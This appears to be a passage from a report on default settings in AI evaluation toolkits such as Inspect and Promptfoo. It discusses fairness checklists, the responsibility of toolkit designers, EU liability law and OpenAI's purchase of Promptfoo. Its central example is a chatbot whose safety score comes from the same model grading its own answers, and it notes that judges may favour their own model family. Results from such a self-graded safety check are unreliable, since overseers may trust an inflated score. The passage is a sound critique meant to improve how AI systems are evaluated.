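Printing the settings with each score would do little to change what the user chooses, but it would help managers, regulators and other researchers who receive the score without seeing the code. It takes the developer little work and the user none. However, a harness can print only the settings it has access to, which may not include a temperature set by the model's provider. Readers may also ignore a long line of settings, and there seems to be no user study of whether they do.

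### Who does the extra work

Most of these remedies give users more work. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this work by asking 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt a general fairness checklist to their own projects. The checklist covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

Participants described adding items for their field (such as health privacy rules), removing those that didn't apply, and rearranging the rest to match how their team worked. One participant's team discusses its checklist at a half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate meeting. Somebody then has to turn each item into a task. One participant loved a question about who would gain or lose power through the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

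Participants mostly thought that project or product managers should adapt the checklist, with advice from data scientists. Far fewer mentioned involving outside experts, such as clinicians. But it was unclear who was responsible for adapting it, and one participant called this a "gray zone". Many were also unsure who should decide whether the team had completed an item properly.

This division of labour could cause more trouble with a toolkit than with a checklist, because anyone can edit a checklist but changing a toolkit's metrics often requires code. The manager who decides what to check may be unable to change the metrics, and the data scientist who can may not know what the manager wants.

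Participants said that discussing which items to keep could make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a shared vocabulary. A team that accepts a default without discussion misses these benefits.

An adapted template can also become a silent default. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that filled in and adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The reused version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

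Only four of the 13 participants had used a fairness checklist before, so most were describing what they would do. Madaio and colleagues leave open whether toolkits require similar work.

### The case for keeping defaults

Standard settings make results comparable. If every company wrote its own judge instructions, one might report a harmful-response rate of 15% and another 30% only because the instructions were worded differently. Gringras cites OLMES, a proposed standard for testing language models. It covers choices such as prompt format because they can change scores on identical questions. A team could run the test twice, once with the standard settings for comparison with others and once with its own settings for its launch decision.

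Defaults can also protect beginners. A novice could easily make a worse choice among AIF360's many metrics than its developers would have. Some people won't run an important check unless the software does it for them. In Harrison and colleagues' study, 34 people saw no notices or saw them only near the end, and none of them calculated error rates for each group themselves. A toolkit that compares these rates automatically is setting a default, but this seems much better than relying on users to run the check themselves.

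Finally, a toolkit that demands too much may go unused. Ten of the 11 practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues said their workplace would adopt a toolkit only if it fit easily into their existing work. Eight noticed that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, the package they normally used to build models. One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted to add fairness questions to existing reviews because coworkers already had "review fatigue". A practitioner who abandons a toolkit after several compulsory questions may check nothing, although neither study measured how often this happens.

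These are good reasons to have defaults, but all of them are compatible with telling users what the defaults are.

### Matching the remedy to the default

Requiring a choice helps only if the user has some basis for choosing. The bank can name a judge other than the model it is testing, but it has no reason to prefer one wording of the judge's instructions to another. It would learn more from running several wordings and seeing how much the results vary.

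| Default | Most suitable remedy | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is the judge | Require a choice, or warn about self-grading | No |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Run several versions and report the range | No |
| Fairness metric | Ask about the purpose of the decision | Only Aequitas as a whole, with six people |
| Code in an example notebook | Warn while the user is working | Yes, with 51 data scientists, but not for copied code |
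| First chart or summary | Show several together | Yes, with seven developers for SHAP and 51 data scientists for error rates |
| Temperature and software version | Keep the default and print it | No |

Pass marks need a different approach, because people who have to supply one may just copy 0.8 from elsewhere. A toolkit could ask for the pass mark and a reason before it shows the result, so that the team can't choose a mark to suit its score. It could also replace "pass" with a count. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed under three of 12 versions of the judge's instructions.

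A missing metric is the hardest default to correct, because a toolkit can't display a result its developers never coded. It could still detect some of the ways users work around the missing metric. If a user converts exam marks to pass or fail just before calling a fairness function, the toolkit could warn that the metric will no longer show how far each student fell short. Retrograde already tracks data through a notebook, so such a warning looks technically feasible.

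## Are toolkit designers responsible for their defaults?

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples tests a customer-service chatbot with Inspect without choosing a judge model. By default, the model behind the chatbot grades its own answers, and Inspect shows a harmful-response rate of 4%. The bank's limit is 5%, so it launches the chatbot. A criminal then gets the chatbot to write a message in the bank's name, and a customer who believes the message loses their savings.

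The bank plainly bears some responsibility for the launch. Whether Inspect's developers do too depends on what "responsible" means. They are causally responsible if their default helped to bring about the launch, morally responsible if they should have designed it differently, and legally responsible if a court or regulator can hold them to account under a particular law. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. For example, a volunteer might deserve criticism for a careless default that no law covers, while some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took every reasonable care.

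### Did the default make a difference?

The default contributed to the launch only if the bank would otherwise have acted differently. If Inspect had stopped with an error, the bank might have named an independent judge, found a rate of 9% and not launched the chatbot. But the launch might still have gone ahead, either because the independent judge found a rate of 4.5% or because managers who had already announced a launch date ignored the 9%.

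We can't tell which of these is most likely, because researchers haven't measured how much self-grading distorts safety scores or how many people leave the judge unset. The bank could partly settle the question for this launch by having another judge grade the saved answers. That would show whether the default changed the score, though not whether a different score would have changed the managers' minds.

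The criminal, the bank, the company that trained the model and the company that sold the bank its computers all contributed to the customer's loss. But contributing to a harm isn't enough to be at fault for it, which also requires something like knowing about a risk and having a reasonable way to reduce it.

### The case for holding designers responsible

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term "choice architect" for anyone who organises the setting in which other people choose. A cafeteria manager has to put some dish first, and the order affects what people take, so the manager can't avoid influencing their choices. Inspect's developers similarly have to decide whether the toolkit stops with an error, uses a fixed model or uses the model under test when a user names no judge.

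This argument shows that developers can't avoid having some influence, but not that they had to have this particular influence. Nobody can fairly blame them for writing a rule about what happens when no judge is set, but people can ask why they chose self-grading. Convenience is a reasonable defence for tests that come with reference answers, but a much weaker one for the bank's fraud test, which has none.

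The developers could also have foreseen the problem. UK AISI tells test authors to make the grader role compulsory when the scorer "must not fall back to the model being evaluated", so it evidently knows that self-grading is sometimes unacceptable. Anyone who has read the research on fairness toolkits would expect some users to copy an example unchanged. The developers could not have predicted this bank or this fraud, but they only needed to know that people would use the default for tests where it works badly.

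The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, responsibility for a misleading default would fall on the toolkit's designer, who can change it once for everybody, whereas thousands of users would each have to find the relevant page of documentation. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used their harness. A default that misled 1% of them would affect more than 3,500 people.

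Requiring the judge would break existing scripts. That is a reason to change the default gradually or only for some tests, but a weak reason to leave it silent.

### What toolkits expect of their users

Besides setting defaults, toolkit designers suggest what testing a system involves and whose job it is by including some tasks and leaving out others. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined this in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, which covers 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Fairlearn, AIF360 and Audit-AI. They chose these from 57 candidates collected in mid-2021 to get a varied set that practitioners seemed likely to use.

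Most of the toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many also recommended that users consult other people, such as those the system might harm, but gave little guidance on finding these people or on what to do with their answers. They were generally written as if an engineer who noticed a problem could get the design changed. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources to help employees organise and gain more say at work.

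Wong and colleagues connect this to the toolkit format. A toolkit has to work in many companies, so its designers leave out details specific to any one company. Users must then put those details back, for example by deciding which groups matter in their setting or which errors do the most damage. Wong and colleagues call this "quite a burden", since the intended users are mostly technical staff who may have no training in making such decisions.

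Designers who expect one engineer to handle the whole evaluation can't rely entirely on the common defence that users know their own situation best. A bank using Inspect knows more about its customers than the toolkit's developers do, but the engineer who runs the test may know little about fraud, and the bank's fraud investigators may never hear about the test.

The analysis covers what toolkit makers wrote, not how people used the toolkits, so it can't show that the wording led anyone to consult fewer colleagues. The team chose toolkits for variety rather than as a representative sample, and collected them before harnesses for language models became common. Fairlearn's maintainers have since added material on the social side of fairness.

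Hollanek's *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* reviews earlier surveys of toolkits and reaches the harsher conclusion that most toolkits oversimplify ethics, which limits how much they can change. Hollanek contrasts them with alternatives inspired by feminist theory and critical design, whose creators reject the idea that ethics can be a box-ticking exercise for engineers. Hollanek advises toolkit makers to keep using the format without overselling it.

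If Hollanek is right that toolkits change little, their designers are less responsible for what companies do but more responsible for their own promises. Wong and colleagues quote documentation for one toolkit in which a model counts as fair "if all fairness metrics are fair". Designers who write this can't easily blame users for believing it.

Numbers also tend to carry authority inside companies. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with people who work on or campaign about technology. Many saw ethics work as a chore. Some gained respect for it by making it automatic and quantitative, while concerns that colleagues raised from personal experience were often dismissed. At the bank, a 4% figure from a software package may well count for more than a fraud investigator's unease. Widder recommends technical practices that make their own limits clear. Here,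 that could simply mean noting beside the 4% that the model graded itself.

### The case against

The bank has duties of its own. A company that releases a chatbot to the public can't excuse itself by saying that a free package allowed it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, asks members in its code of ethics to evaluate systems thoroughly and analyse their risks. The bank's engineers could have read how Inspect selects a judge and named another with a few words on the command line. The bank also chose the 5% limit and decided to launch.

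This is a strong argument for blaming the bank, but the developers can be at fault too. The same professional code applies to people who write toolkits. The bank's negligence would excuse the developers completely only if nobody could have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that users will leave a default setting unchanged.

Open-source licences appear to offer a simpler defence, but they only allocate legal risk and don't change whether a default was chosen carelessly. Promptfoo and Inspect both use the MIT licence, which supplies the software "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. The bank accepted those terms when it installed the package, so it would struggle to sue over a poor default. The defrauded customer never agreed to them.

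Volunteers who share code in their spare time have a better excuse for their defaults, because they can't anticipate every use and heavy demands might discourage them from sharing at all. But technology companies helped write 16 of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues examined, while open-source communities helped write only two. Inspect comes from a government institute with paid staff. It seems fair to expect more from companies and government institutes than from volunteers, especially about a setting that affects almost every user.

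Employers may have the most influence because, as Balayn and colleagues' participants pointed out, they often have the final say on a launch. If the bank's managers allowed only one afternoon for testing, they share the blame if an engineer accepted the defaults. If they would have launched regardless of the score, the default made no difference. But designers know that deadlines are common, and a default that is safe only when users have plenty of time doesn't suit the people who use toolkits.

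### How responsibility disappears between modules

Several people could have prevented the self-grading, and each can point to somebody else.

| Who | What they could have done | What they might say |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect's developers | Raise an error when nobody names a judge | Test authors can already require one |
| The fraud test's author | Make the grader role compulsory | Users expect a test to run with a short command |
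| The bank's engineer | Name an independent judge | The test came ready-made |
| The bank's manager | Ask how the engineer got the 4% | The summary showed only a score |

Developers now build AI systems largely from modules that other people wrote. In a 2023 study based on interviews with 27 AI engineers, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found that the engineers often felt questions about harm were not theirs to answer. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding, people take responsibility for the parts they control directly and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

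Dividing software into modules lets people work on one part without understanding the rest, but some faults exist only when the parts are combined. Self-grading is harmless in some tests, and a fraud test without reference answers is sensible. Together they produce an unreliable score, and no one listed in the table wrote both.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find someone who can fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) makes a similar point about single organisations, where several teams can share responsibility without any of them being answerable. The bank could have both problems.

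*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party contributed, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The organisation using the AI system would stay primarily responsible, partly because the proposal aims to add responsible parties without excusing anyone. The proposal is about regulation, but its criteria also work as a rough moral test.

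By these criteria, the bank carries most of the responsibility, because it alone controlled the launch and it knew how a fraudulent message could harm a customer. Inspect's developers have a smaller share. They wrote the rule, knew that it didn't suit some tests and could have changed it for everyone, but they deserve less criticism than if they had hidden it, because they documented it and offered a compulsory setting. The test's author is less responsible than the bank but more responsible than the developers, having been best placed to see that the default didn't suit the test.

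The developers would deserve little of the blame if Inspect had printed a prominent warning that the bank's engineer ignored. They might deserve most of it if the documentation had wrongly described the judge as independent.

### European laws about defaults

Lawmakers have already regulated defaults in other kinds of software. The European Union has the most relevant rules, and they differ in whom they hold responsible.

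| EU law | Who has the duty | What it requires of defaults | Free open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how to use personal data | Use only the data needed for each purpose | No general exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | Supply a secure configuration | Covered only if supplied commercially |
| AI Act, rules for suppliers | The supplier and the maker of a high-risk AI system | Nothing specific | Exempt, except for general-purpose AI models |
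| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer of a product or component | Nothing specific, but an unsafe default could make a product defective | Covered only if supplied commercially |

The GDPR's rule on data protection by default requires an organisation to limit how much personal data it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them, unless the person concerned chooses otherwise. The duty falls on the organisation using the data, even if another company wrote the software. Lawmakers only encourage software makers to help. A similar rule for testing would make the bank responsible for Inspect's defaults.

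By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply products that are secure by default, so that a buyer who changes nothing still gets reasonable protection. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026.

According to the European Commission, the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Selling an enterprise edition can count, so a company that gives away a basic harness and sells an advanced one may be covered. But the Act concerns protection against attacks. It might apply to a harness that exposed the bank's test data by default, but probably not to one with a lenient judge, because leniency is a measurement flaw.

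Both laws depend on one option being clearly safer. Collecting less data protects privacy, and closing an unused connection protects security. Settings in evaluation toolkits rarely have a clearly safer option. A stricter judge might stop a dangerous launch, or reject a harmless chatbot and lead the bank to choose a worse one. Lawmakers would find it hard to write a general rule on the wording of a judge's instructions. Self-grading is an easier case, since using a different capable model as the judge seems better in nearly every safety test.

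Under the AI Act, a company that supplies tools for a high-risk AI system and the company that uses or integrates them must agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will provide. An introductory passage of the Act mentions testing and evaluation among the purposes of such tools, which suggests that lawmakers had evaluation toolkits in mind. But a toolkit that runs before launch and never becomes part of the system may not count, and free open-source tools are exempt in any case.

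The agreement only has to help the system's maker comply with the law, so it needn't cover defaults. Under the Act, the maker chooses the test, but must use metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose and set them in advance. The bank's chatbot is probably not high-risk, but a model that decides who gets a loan would be. A bank that borrowed a toolkit's pass mark for that model without considering whether it suited the model's purpose could be breaking the rule, while the toolkit's developer would not.

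### Could an injured person sue the toolkit's maker?

The revised Product Liability Directive goes further, because it makes manufacturers pay compensation for defective products whether or not they were at fault. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, but source code on its own does not.

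The defrauded customer would probably get nothing from the toolkit's maker under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses like the customer's. It also excludes discrimination, so a job applicant could not use it against the maker of a fairness toolkit that passed a biased model. Other laws may help these people, but mostly in claims against the bank or the employer.

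The directive matters more if somebody gets hurt. Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot in the same way, and it gives dangerous advice that injures a patient. The patient could claim against the chatbot's manufacturer. A claim against the harness's maker would face three obstacles:

- **Open source:** the directive doesn't apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Inspect, which a government institute gives away, is probably exempt. When a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer answers for its defects.
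- **Component or not:** a component must be integrated into the product or connected to it. A harness that the company used before launch and then set aside seems to be neither. A judge that checks every answer while the chatbot is running would be much more likely to qualify.
- **Cause:** the patient must normally prove that a defect caused the injury. Here that means showing that a better judge would have changed the company's decision.

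A patient might avoid the question of components by treating a commercial harness as a defective product in its own right. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and the European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. A harness that tests for safety is a little like a smoke alarm, but it gives a score to a company that may ignore it instead of warning the people in danger. No court seems to have considered the comparison, and it would be a bold claim to bring.

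If a claim reached that stage, some familiar defences would fail. A manufacturer can't use a licence to avoid compensating an injured person. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so mentioning self-grading in the documentation might not be enough. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its effect once the injured person shows that it is likely.

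National parliaments have to write the directive into their own laws, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished, with drafts ready in twelve other countries. The Austrian government had published a draft but not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The law will therefore vary between countries for a while.

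The designers of most free toolkits currently face little legal risk from a bad default. That may be sensible, since strict liability could drive volunteers away. But designers then have little legal reason to improve their defaults, so the pressure to do so has to come from users or from the designers' own standards.

### When the toolkit's owner also sells the models

Responsibility is easier to assign when one company fills several of the roles. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and continue the open-source project. The deal had not yet closed, but the project's code repository now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

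OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a popular tool for testing its own models and those of its competitors. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it. OpenAI could gain from a lenient judge, from test prompts that its models handle well, or from being slow to fix a fault that makes them look better. There is no evidence that it has done any of this. Promptfoo's founders promise to keep supporting models from many companies, and because the code is open, competitors can check it or make their own version.

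The default judge also doesn't favour OpenAI in any obvious way. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the toolkit's general-purpose scorer picks a judge based on which company's access key the user has. A team with an OpenAI key gets GPT-5, and a team with only an Anthropic key gets Claude Sonnet 5. An older copy of the documentation lists GPT-4 for everyone, so Promptfoo seems to have once relied more heavily on OpenAI's models than it does now.

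A different weakness of the rule is that the judge will tend to come from the same family as the model under test, because a team that uses one company's models often has only that company's API key. Judges may favour models from their own family, and this bias would help every company's models, not just OpenAI's.

Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* also describes a route to self-grading. If a user enters the model under test in the `defaultTest.provider` field and names no judge, that model usually grades its own answers. In red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful behaviour, it can do so even when the user has named a different judge in `defaultTest.options.provider`. If this had happened to the bank's engineer, they would have a far better excuse, because the software would have overridden their attempt to avoid self-grading. Promptfoo documents the problem and a workaround, but a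 user who thinks they have already chosen a judge has little reason to look for either.

OpenAI also influences who uses Promptfoo. It scheduled its own hosted testing product, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. Some teams will therefore move from a label grader that apparently required them to name a judge to a package that supplies one. OpenAI's *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) does advise them to check any judge they recreate before relying on it. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out the more basic danger that a team's release process might keep approving new versions after its tests have stopped running.

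A company that sells models can affect other people's tests without owning a toolkit, because it decides when to withdraw a model that they use as a judge. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Three benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study use GPT-4o mini as a judge. Their maintainers will have to pick another, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons for retiring old models, but the choice of replacement will affect how later models score.

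Fairlearn and AIF360 also came from companies that build AI systems, which are often the ones with the money and expertise to build good tests. Some of these companies have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, as Microsoft did when it gave Vally a judge model from Anthropic. A rule against AI companies owning evaluation toolkits would probably leave practitioners with fewer and worse tools.

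Disclosure rules would be a milder response. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among OpenAI's procedures for letting outside organisations assess its models. The announcement of the Promptfoo purchase contains nothing similar for the people who choose Promptfoo's defaults. OpenAI could publish its reasons for each change to the default judge and show how the old and new judges grade the same answers from several companies' models.

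If the bank had used Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model with an OpenAI key, OpenAI would have supplied the model, the judge and the rule for choosing the judge. The bank would still be responsible for the launch, but OpenAI would find it much harder than Inspect's developers would to argue that someone else's module was at fault.
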